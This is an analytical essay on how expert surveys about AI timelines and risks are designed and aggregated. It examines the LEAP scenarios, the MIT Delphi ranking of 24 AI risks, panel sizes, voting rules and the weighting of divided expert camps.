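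One of the LEAP report's authors replied, noting that such posts are not official FRI positions. The author said respondents had to pick the scenario that best matched their view, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. More scenarios, the author said, would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse, and other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents had thought the slow scenario was already a reality. The reply deals with the complaint about missing outcomes, but not with the worry that the scenarios influence the answers. Testing that requires showing different scenarios to different people. The author said LEAP includes tests of framing and FRI would share the results later.

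The critic also questioned how FRI reported the answers. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. An expected vote share is not a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. FRI later corrected the wording. The distinction matters for ranking because a scenario's value of information depends on its probability, which the vote shares do not provide.

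The slow-progress scenario in the Wave 9 forecasts also includes useful AI assistants, so the fivefold difference in risk is between rapid and slower progress, not between rapid progress and none. Experts might give an even lower risk if AI stopped improving altogether.

### Two other lists made from text

In a review published by RAND, an American research organisation, Sarma and colleagues sort disagreements about AGI into three cruxes. The capability crux is whether existing deep-learning methods will reach AGI with more compute and data or developers need new methods. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy and society. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would continue to improve after reaching human level on key cognitive tasks. The reviewers devised these categories themselves and did not derive them from a count of experts' answers. Language models drafted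 most of the review under human direction.

Sarma and colleagues call capability arguably the central disagreement, and it is the only one of the three cruxes that is mainly about when AGI arrives. It combines two questions that other writers often treat separately, whether scaling will continue to bring gains and whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence. Compute, data and algorithms all fall under this crux, so the scheme cannot rank them.

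The second list comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts in early 2025. It asked when people will create digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median answer was a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad grouped and paraphrased the written comments, then ordered them roughly by how significant and common they judged them to be. A point can therefore rank high because many experts made it or because Caviola and Saad thought it important, and an entry can rest on a single comment.

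Caviola and Saad report that by far the most common barrier was a catastrophe that prevents the creation of digital minds. Other barriers include regulation, a decision not to create them, and the time needed to get enough energy. Their separate list of AI timeline factors includes the current pace of progress, a possible race between the US and China, and US government actions that had shortened timelines. It also includes other experts' timelines and the expectation that AGI will arrive soon, which are beliefs about the timeline rather than causes of it.

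The table shows where several possible drivers fit in the two schemes.

| Possible driver | Sarma and colleagues | Caviola and Saad |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of current methods | the capability crux | one AI timeline factor |
| Shortage of training data | an argument within the capability crux | no entry |
| US–China competition | pressure to adopt AI, under diffusion | one AI timeline factor |
| Regulation | an obstacle to diffusion | a barrier to digital minds |
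| Preventive catastrophe | no category | the most common barrier |

The choice of categories affects how important regulation appears. Sarma and colleagues place it under diffusion, where its main effect is to delay the use of AI. But the regulation that Caviola and Saad list as a barrier could also slow AI development itself. A reader who looked only at Sarma and colleagues' capability crux might therefore overlook that governments could influence when AGI arrives.

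When answers are written text, analysts can also redraw the categories after collecting them. Suppose that among 100 explanations, 40 mention regulation, 25 chips, 20 electricity and 15 data centres, so regulation ranks first. If the analyst merges the last three into a single compute category, it could contain anywhere from 25 to 60 explanations, depending on how much the groups overlap. Compute could therefore overtake regulation even though the answers haven't changed.

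The question also limits which drivers can appear. Caviola and Saad asked for the probability of digital minds by particular years, so any risk of a catastrophe that prevents them lowers the answer, especially for later years. LEAP's panelists gave a date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The risk of a catastrophe that prevents AGI would lower their 80% probability of AGI this century but have little effect on their median date of 2050. Catastrophe, the most common barrier in the digital minds survey, therefore had almost no chance of appearing among the reasons for LEAP's date.

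## The MIT Delphi study: 24 AI risks ranked by 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, gave experts a fixed list of 24 AI risks and asked for numerical answers, whereas LEAP lets its panelists choose which factors to mention. The team collected the answers between September and November 2025 and published them in June 2026. The answers produced at least four different rankings of the 24 risks.

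Most of the 24 risks are harms or kinds of misuse, such as fraud, toxic content and loss of privacy. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities come closest to being drivers, because a change in either would probably change the size of several others.

### Three rounds

The anonymous rounds of a Delphi study let experts learn from one another without meeting. Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or with the majority. Repeated rounds should clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions but not the real ones, so the experts can still be divided at the end.

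In September, the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October, they saw how the whole group had answered, along with the anonymous comments, and could change their ratings. The November round worked the same way. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The organisers invited 826 people, who were either listed in a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals or nominated by other participants. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 of the 272 experts presumably came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies.

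Experts rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about, so the panel behind each severity score is much smaller than the full 272. It had 163 experts for lack of transparency, 120 for dangerous capabilities, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, 80 for power centralization, 71 for false information, 68 for competitive dynamics and 34 for environmental harm.

### The severity scale

For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm for the five years to late 2030, once for each of two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The scale describes each level for ten areas of harm, two of which appear here.

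| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | none, or minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

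If an expert gives level k the probability pₖ, that expert's severity score for the risk is

s = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅.

The mean severity is the average of these scores. Like the Borda count, it assumes equal gaps between levels. The lower bound for financial loss is 100,000 times higher at level 5 than at level 3, but the score is only two points higher. Two risks can therefore have the same mean severity but different chances of catastrophe. A split of 20% catastrophic, 30% severe, 30% substantial and 20% minor gives a score of 3.5. A split of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% gives the same score with half the chance of catastrophe.

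The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot test, the organisers raised the threshold for a financial catastrophe because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but they left the level below unchanged. One expert asked which level to choose for a loss in that range.

Some experts also seem to have read the threshold as a five-year total. Several comments treat $20 billion a year as catastrophic, which adds up to $100 billion by 2030. One expert argued that AI-enabled financial scams are already a catastrophe on that reading. An expert who pictured a single $100 billion disaster would have given fraud a much lower rating.

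It is also unclear how much of a harm should be attributed to AI. A reader of Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post by one of the study's organisers, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. The reader suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may just have become associated with risks that existed anyway. An expert on the panel raised a similar problem, asking whether the harm from a biased medical formula should include every death it contributes to or only those that the most likely alternative would have avoided.

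### Four orders of the same risks

The table compares seven of the risks. Square brackets contain 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Among experts' top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 12% | 26.8% |
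| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 7% | outside top five |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | 7% | outside top five |
| Environmental harm | outside top five | 17% | 12% | outside top five |
| AI misalignment | outside top five | about 17% | 9% | outside top five |

The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from a trade press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. Both figures warrant some caution because the article wrongly names fraud, rather than weapons and cyberattacks, as the experts' most common top concern.

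The mean severity scores of the first- and fifth-ranked risks differ by only 0.05 points. A heading on the project's summary page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, names only the three risks that scored 3.49 as the most severe. Power centralization scored 0.02 points lower.

Ranking the risks by probability of catastrophe separates them more clearly than ranking by mean severity, and changes their order. Competitive dynamics drops from joint first to roughly level with environmental harm and misalignment. False information drops from fifth to eighth at best, since governance failure, at 14%, also overtakes it. The catastrophe ranking deserves more weight than the severity ranking for allocating spending in proportion to expected deaths or dollar losses, because catastrophes account for most of the expected damage.

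Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mistakenly presents the five risks with the highest mean severity as the five most likely catastrophes. Its list includes false information, at 12.8%, but omits environmental harm and misalignment.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive chart, avoids this confusion by letting readers switch between the measures. But it describes the probability of catastrophe as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although every expert could give some probability to every level. An average of 21.5% could mean that every expert said 21.5%, or that about a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest saw no chance of it.

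The probabilities for different risks also can't be added up. Eighteen of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they largely described the same disasters, it could be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

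### With mitigations

Competitive dynamics moves the most when the scenario changes. Its probability of catastrophe falls by about ten percentage points to 7%, which ranks it seventh at best. Environmental harm falls by only about five points to 12%, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The other two risks still above 10% are power centralization and, at 11%, inequality and unemployment.

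Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why some risks fall more than others: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or those risks may have started higher. A higher starting value can't fully explain the fall in competitive dynamics. Dangerous capabilities falls by 44% of its starting value, and the same proportional fall would leave competitive dynamics at about 9%. One expert thought industry could reduce competition between developers fairly easily, for example by setting up a mutual insurer through which they police each other, but was less sure about competition between countries.

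For someone choosing what to work on, a large expected fall in risk from mitigation may be a better reason to act than a high starting risk. But the falls reported here are weak evidence, because the organisers deliberately kept the description of mitigations short. One expert may have imagined strict international agreements and another a few voluntary audits. The organisers also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

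### Why overreliance moves from 20th to 8th

The fourth ranking comes from a separate question, in which experts saw the whole list, including risks outside their expertise, and picked up to three that most concerned them as causes of harm over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%, disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality with 21.6% each. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have received 12.5%.

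Overreliance and unsafe use of AI came eighth by this measure but 20th by severity. This may be because the severity score comes from up to 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance, while the picks come from the whole panel. People outside a field may choose risks they have recently read about or seen, and most experts have probably seen someone trust a chatbot too much. Saeri and colleagues mention such salience effects as one possibility.

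They also suggest that experts weighed concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture. Its ten areas do not include emotional dependence, loss of skill or the gradual weakening of human judgment. One expert who picked overreliance described a silent, self-reinforcing erosion of judgment that would be hard to reverse. This has no obvious place on the scale. Another, rating the severity of overreliance, thought of lawyers who had filed court documents containing material invented by AI. That could cost $10,000 a case, so it would take many cases to reach a high level on the scale.

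The published data should be enough to test these explanations. If the experts who gave overreliance low severity ratings also picked it as a top concern, the scale probably did not measure something they cared about. If the picks came mainly from people who had not rated it, salience would be the more likely explanation.

The scale is more clearly unsuited to AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, because none of its areas of harm covers AI systems. The organisers told experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn readers not to take its low rating as a judgment that it is unimportant.

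The picks also depend on how the organisers divided the list. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality overlap but are separate entries. As a single entry, they would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many people picked both, and could have ranked first. An entry combining weapons and cyberattacks with dangerous capabilities would have received between 26.8% and 48.4%.

### Which risks stay near the top

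Only dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization are in the top five of all four rankings. Competitive dynamics, one of the two items closest to a driver, is near the top by mean severity but not in the ranking with mitigations or among the experts' picks.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent rankings would be. The mean severity and the probability of catastrophe under business as usual come from the same answers, and the mitigation figures come from the same people rating the same risks. Only the picks come from a different question. Two of the three stable items, dangerous capabilities and weapons, also overlap.

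The published intervals leave most of the order among the five most severe risks uncertain. A rough calculation can estimate the differences between risks by treating their raters as independent and deriving standard errors from the widths of those intervals. The difference between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 12, so the order of these two risks, the closest to being drivers, could be reversed. The difference between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 points, with an interval from about 2 to 15. Of the ten possible pairs, only this one and weapons versus false information seem distinguishable, and neither would pass a strict correction for ten comparisons. The true intervals may be narrower or wider because some experts rated several of these risks. Ranks also need their own confidence sets,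 because intervals for scores do not translate directly into intervals for ranks.

The interval widths also show how much the experts disagreed. For weapons and cyberattacks, an interval of 15.1% to 27.5% with 84 raters implies a standard deviation of about 29 points, which is larger than the average. Many experts must have given a low probability and some a very high one.

The order by mean severity is even less reliable. If one of the 68 experts who rated competitive dynamics had scored it two points lower, its mean would have fallen by 0.03, putting it behind power centralization. Separating scores this close would take far more raters than any of these risks had.

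The picks also have a wide margin of error. According to the paper, all 272 experts saw this question, but no whole number of people out of 272 gives 21.6%. The four published percentages match 57, 50, 47 and 46 people out of 213, so probably only 213 answered. First and fifth place would then be 11 people apart, and the 95% interval around 26.8% would extend about six points either way, enough to include the percentages for all the other risks in the top five.

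### Between the rounds

Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how much the averages changed after each round. The supplement labels its example of severity feedback as Round 3 and its example of vulnerability feedback as Rounds 2 and 3, so experts may have had only one chance to revise their severity ratings.

The experts' comments show that some changed their minds. One raised their ratings for competitive dynamics after reading that developers cutting corners on safety could cause severe accidents. Another changed education's rating from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. Others said they were keeping their ratings, including one on environmental harm and one on overreliance. The organisers selected these comments as representative and clearly written, so the comments don't show how common revisions were.

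An unchanged rating isn't strong evidence of conviction either, because the forms came with each expert's earlier answers filled in and keeping them took no effort. The feedback could also be sparse. The supplement's example shows 12 comments on the severity of misalignment, though 125 experts claimed expertise in it. An AI-generated summary appeared above the comments, and at least one expert replied to a sentence in the summary.

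### What counted as consensus

Saeri and colleagues applied their definition of consensus only to ratings of how vulnerable different groups are and how responsible they are for addressing each risk, not to ratings of severity. The definition required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% to be exactly on the median. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%, and the chart captions mention only the first condition.

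These differences matter when the median is at the end of the scale. Among the ratings of how vulnerable each group is, 81% of those with a median of 5 reached consensus, against 14% of those with a median of 3. But a median of 5 means that at least half the experts answered 5, so the second condition is almost met automatically, which is not the case for a median of 3. If the organisers applied both conditions, part of the stronger agreement at the extremes comes from the definition of consensus.

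For severity, the researchers averaged the experts' probability distributions and did not try to define what would count as agreement. They report that experts disagreed most about the probability of a catastrophe, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI welfare. Two of the three risks that stay near the top of every ranking are therefore among the most disputed.

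### Who rated what

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters and may be more worried about AI than their peers. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and those who rate only their own speciality may be even more concerned. If this concern raised every rating equally, the order would stay the same. But if weapons specialists are more alarmed about weapons than privacy specialists are about privacy, weapons will rank too high. Asking some experts to rate risks outside their speciality would help measure the effect, though their answers would be less informed.

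The organisers also suspect that experts can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change, which could raise the severity ratings for weapons and cyberattacks relative to inequality. The severity scale may also put unequal harms at the same level. It counts permanent authoritarian rule as catastrophic alongside a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues think it might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths.

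Experts also disagreed about whether to count a cause's later effects, which makes the ranking of drivers harder to interpret. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another rated lack of transparency low because other items on the list already covered the harm it leads to. Both approaches are reasonable, but a driver's rank depends on which one experts use. Racing does little damage until someone releases an unsafe system, so competitive dynamics would probably have ranked much lower if everyone had used the second approach, and higher if everyone had used the first.

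## What small and divided panels can support

A ranking can be unreliable because the panel is too small, or because its members belong to different camps. On a small panel, much of the order is due to chance, and recruiting more people of the same kind makes it more stable. On a divided panel, the winner can depend on the counting method even after more such people are recruited. Four of the nine experts on the invented panel put compute first and five put it last. With ninety experts in the same proportions, compute would still win on first places, algorithms under the Borda count, and research automation by majorities.

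### How many experts a gap requires

Suppose every expert scores two drivers, and the analyst subtracts one score from the other. Let σ be the standard deviation of these differences and δ the true gap between the two mean scores. The number of experts needed to detect the gap is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ².

Here z₁ is 1.96 if the analyst accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist. (z₁ + z₂)² is then about 7.85. With σ = 1, detecting a gap of 0.5 points takes about 31 experts and detecting a gap of 0.05 points takes about 3,100, because a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many people.

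Only 0.05 points separated first place from fifth in Saeri and colleagues' severity ranking, and between 68 and 120 experts rated each of those five risks. Reliably detecting a gap that small between two risks would take about 6,300 people per risk if the risks had entirely separate raters and each group's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.

The smallest gap that a survey of n experts can reliably detect is 2.8σ/√n. With σ = 1, that is about one point for eight experts, 0.17 for 272 and 0.07 for 1,580. The figure for eight is too low because the formula treats σ as known. The formula also applies only to a single pair of items chosen in advance. A list of 24 items contains 276 pairs, and a strict correction for testing them all raises the number of experts needed to detect a gap of 0.5 from 31 to about 84.

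Outliers raise σ and therefore the number of experts needed to confirm a lead. In the conditional trees study, the superforecasters' top question for 2030 led the second by 1.87 percentage points, but a single answer of 25% raised the standard deviation of the top question's scores to nearly 9. If the differences between superforecasters' scores on the two questions varied about as much, confirming the lead would take about 170 superforecasters instead of eight.

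Panels of about ten experts, the usual size, are better suited to estimating quantities than to ranking drivers. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, in Resources, describes a World Health Organization study in which 74 experts on 134 overlapping panels estimated how readily pathogens spread through food. Such an estimate can be useful even if its interval is wide, but when two drivers have wide, overlapping intervals, the estimates don't establish which driver ranks higher.

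More experts also help less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n has the information of only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent experts. With ρ = 0.2, nine experts are worth about three and a half independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under five. Beyond a few dozen, only a different kind of expert adds much.

### Three or four raters per item

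In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 research areas in AI reliability and security. Of the 515 invited, 53 rated at least one area, so each area received only about five assessments on average. Raters scored importance from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. They scored tractability by how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two means to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25, and dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question.

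Four of the five leading areas had three or four raters each. The last two columns below show what would happen if one rater had scored the area's importance two points lower and nothing else had changed. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Research area | Importance raters | Promise | Promise after one change | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling patterns | 3 | 21.25 | 18.42 | 6th |
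| CBRN evaluations | 3 | 20.22 | 17.33 | 14th |
| Evaluating deception and persuasion | 4 | 20.19 | 18.06 | joint 8th |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 19.70 | 18.77 | 5th |
| Cyber evaluations | 4 | 19.13 | 17.00 | joint 14th |

Multiplication makes these scores more sensitive to individual ratings. If one of n importance ratings changes by c points, the mean importance changes by c/n, and the promise score changes by c/n times the mean tractability, which is above 4 for all five areas. A two-point change in one rating moves the score for emergence by 2.8 points. Detecting latent capabilities had the most raters, with sixteen rating importance, so the same change moves its score by only 0.5 points.

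Agent monitoring is the best-supported area in the top five, but even its rank is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues report variances of 0.50 for its importance and 0.44 for its tractability, which are among the lowest in the survey. If the two means are treated as independent, the 95% interval for its promise score is roughly 17 to 22.5, which covers every score from first place to sixteenth.

Areas rated by few people also tend to rank near the top or bottom, because a few enthusiasts or sceptics can give an area a very high or very low mean. Eight of the 76 ranked areas had only three importance ratings each, and they came 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th. Several belong to the same category, so the same few people probably rated them. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory, and they cite the low ranks of three topics in deep-learning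 theory, each of which only three people rated.

If an area needed five ratings on each question to be ranked, instead of three, only agent monitoring would remain from the original top five. Latent capabilities would come second, followed by three areas concerned with interactions among several AI agents.

The product of two average ratings can also differ from every rater's own score. Suppose one rater gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Each rater's promise score would be 5 × 1 = 5, but multiplying the averages gives 3 × 3 = 9. Multiplying each person's ratings before averaging would avoid this.

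O'Brien and colleagues warn that the results are only directional, but they recommend funding evaluations of dangerous capabilities partly because of "strong expert consensus", which is hard to establish with three or four raters. Some respondents may also have rated their own research, because they were mainly first authors of papers that exemplified each area and they chose which categories to rate. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers could not check.

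More raters would fix much of this, but they wouldn't necessarily resolve disagreement. Twelve people rated the importance of building verifiable and robust AI architectures, with a mean of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63. Eight 5s, three 2s and a 1 would produce those figures. Adding a hundred raters with the same split would make the mean more precise, but most raters would still strongly agree and a third would still disagree.

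### Agreement on the invented panel

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures how far a panel's rankings agree. Add up the places each driver received, and let D be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With n experts and m drivers,

W = 12D / [n²(m³ − m)].

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every driver has the same total. On the invented panel the totals are 20 for algorithms, 21 for research automation, 25 for funding, 29 for compute and 40 for regulation. Their average is 27, so D is 262 and W is about 0.32. To test this against chance, the analyst compares n(m − 1)W, here 11.6, with a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Random rankings would produce a W at least this large about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

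The nine experts agree more than chance would explain, even though the rules produce three different winners. Most of that agreement concerns regulation, which nobody ranks above fourth and which contributes 169 of the 262. Without regulation, W falls to 0.04 and p rises to about 0.77. The experts agree on what matters least but have no detectable agreement on the rest, so a significant W is poor evidence about which driver belongs at the top of a ranking.

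Agreement is much stronger within the two camps, with W at 0.95 among the four experts who put compute first and 0.86 among the other five. Some of the increase is automatic, because the split was chosen after seeing where the experts placed compute, and splitting any set of rankings by one driver will make each group look more united. An analyst who suspects that a panel contains camps should ideally define them with a separate question and then compare their rankings.

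Leave-one-out checks remove each expert in turn and recalculate the result to show how much it depends on that expert. Algorithms lead research automation by 25 to 24 in the Borda count, but removing any one of the four experts who rank compute first ends that lead. Removing either of the two who rank research automation third produces a tie at 22, and removing either of the other two puts research automation ahead by 23 to 22. Removing any one of the four also ends compute's sole lead in first-place rankings.

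The other five experts matter just as much under Copeland's rule. Research automation beats both compute and algorithms by a majority of one, so removing any of the five turns both wins into ties. With each tie counted as half a point, algorithms then match research automation's score or take the lead. Every expert on this panel can therefore change the winner under at least one rule by not taking part.

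### Means, medians and trimming

Compute's average place on the invented panel is 3.2, but nobody placed it second, third or fourth. The choice of summary statistic matters most for a driver that splits the panel this way. The table shows compute's place under four summary statistics, before and after one of the five panelists who put it last moves it to first.

| Summary | Before | After one expert switches |
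|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Median | 5 | 1 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Separate summaries by camp | 1 (four experts), 5 (five experts) | 1 (five experts), 5 (four experts) |

The median is stable only if unusual answers are a small minority. When experts split into two camps of similar size, it is the least stable of the four summaries, because it falls in whichever camp is larger. The mean moves only slightly, but both before and after the move it is a rank that no expert chose.

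McCaslin and colleagues argued for the mean because an outlier may represent a real faction. The argument for the median is that extreme answers are often mistakes, and recent evidence from forecasting tournaments supports it. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They combined the first thirty forecasts on each question by the mean and by the median, then scored both results with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The median was generally more accurate, which they attribute to its lower sensitivity to outliers.

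The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters also supports using the median, though it did not test the median against the mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on the 38 questions resolved so far, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts but no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

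Applying these results to rankings of AI drivers requires some caution. Karvetski and colleagues had thirty forecasts per question, on events that resolved within weeks or months. An extreme forecast on such a question is quite likely to be an error. But an expert who gives compute ten years of influence when most say zero may have a different theory of how AI progresses, and no outcome has yet shown that theory to be wrong.

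Trimming, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, is a compromise between the mean and the median. It would have removed the 25% answer that decided first place in the conditional trees study. But trimming is designed for a few outlying answers, and on the invented panel four of the nine members rated compute 1. Dropping one answer at each end leaves three 1s and four 5s, so compute's average barely changes.

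Probabilities can also be averaged as log-odds, by converting each probability p to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), averaging these values and converting the result back. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combining AI models' forecasts, lists this log-odds mean alongside the arithmetic mean and the median. For the experts' 16.8% and the superforecasters' 0.25% in the conditional trees study, the arithmetic mean is 8.5% and the log-odds mean is 2.2%. The log-odds mean gives more weight to how close the superforecasters' estimate is to zero, because 0.25% and 1% are far apart on the log-odds scale. Neither camp believes either average, and choosing between them amounts to choosing how much influence each camp should have.

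### Weighting by track record

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy could settle a disagreement between camps if one camp had clearly forecast better. Forecasters do differ in skill. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next, on a measure that also rewarded answering more questions. Keeping only the ten or twenty of thirty forecasters with the best records gave some of the clearest improvements in the combined forecast.

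However, skill on short-term questions did not predict beliefs about long-term risk in the 2022 tournament. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold much the same range of views on extinction, giving more weight to the accurate ones will, on average, barely change the group's estimate. Track records still have some value, but they can't be used to decide which camp to believe, at least until questions with longer horizons resolve.

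The result also depends on which questions are used to measure past accuracy. Across the 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were nearly equally accurate. On four measures of AI progress, however, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. For example, the experts had given an 8.6% chance to AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Weighting the groups by their accuracy on all the questions would therefore treat them alike, but using only the AI questions would favour the experts. The AI questions are more relevant, but there are only four, and faster AI progress than expected would have affected them all at once.

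In medicine, Bojke and colleagues recommend choosing people who know about the quantity in question over people trained in probability and statistics. For AI drivers, this still leaves the problem of deciding whose knowledge counts.

### Keeping the camps apart

The alternative is not to combine the camps. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold for River Rehabilitation*, a study of how to choose among river projects, argues that large differences between experts can reveal different schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to work through the consequences of each view separately than to merge them. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) likewise treats combining judgments as a case-by-case decision.

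On the invented panel, separate Borda counts give these orders:

- The four compute-first experts rank compute first and algorithms second, with research automation and funding tied for third and regulation last.
- The other five rank research automation first, then funding, algorithms, regulation and compute.

These lists are more informative than any combined ranking because they show that algorithms are the only driver certain to be in the top three for both camps, and that compute's rank depends entirely on which camp is right. A funder could support work on algorithms without deciding which camp is right, and pay for research on the disagreement about compute.

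Separate rankings for each camp are a problem when a decision needs one answer. An agency with a single budget must eventually weigh the camps against each other, and if its analysts don't choose the weights openly, someone else will choose them informally. Separate rankings also rest on even fewer people, here groups of four and five. And the more camps an analyst is willing to recognise, the easier it becomes to give every eccentric opinion its own ranking.

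Mixture models estimate the camps from the rankings themselves. Instead of one set of Plackett-Luce weights for the whole panel, the analyst assumes that a share π of experts belongs to one camp and the rest to another, each with its own weights:

P(ranking) = π · P(ranking | camp 1) + (1 − π) · P(ranking | camp 2).

The computer looks for the share and the two sets of weights that make the panel's answers most probable, then gives each expert a probability of belonging to each camp. Nobody has to label the experts beforehand, and an expert with mixed views can count partly towards both.

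A mixture needs far more data than a single model. Only the ratios between weights matter, so five drivers require four free numbers per camp, and two camps and the share π require nine in all, as many as there are rankings in the invented panel. For Saeri and colleagues' 24 risks, two camps would require 47. A unanimous camp adds another problem. All four compute-first experts put compute at the top, so the best-fitting weight for compute in that camp is infinitely large, and the fitted model gives zero probability to a fifth member ranking another driver first. A mixture could be well worth fitting to surveys with hundreds of respondents, such as the AI Impacts surveys, but for a panel of nine, reading the rankings is probably just as good.

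### Who gets invited

The analysis so far takes each camp's share of the panel as given, but the organisers largely determine those shares when they choose whom to invite. If they had replaced one of the five experts who ranked compute last with someone who ranked it first, compute would have won every majority contest instead of losing them all.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) covers a small, divided panel of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk and agreed to have their answers published. Their mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 34%, and the median was 25%. Most estimates were below the mean, but a second cluster was at 50% or above, including nine people who said 70% or more.

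The standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 40% around the average, which describes the uncertainty about people like those at the summit. Among the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' latest round, the average for a similar outcome was 18.3%, well below that interval, though the questions were not identical. Surveying more summit attendees would not close this gap.

The organisers acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards people who already take these risks seriously. One commenter on the survey estimated that the invited group represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The commenter also said that widely read memos circulated before the event had promoted preventing people from using AI to seize power, which then became one of the highest-scoring priorities. An organiser accepted that the group had been selected for certain views but thought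 the memos had less influence, partly because many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that such an event should include, including academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

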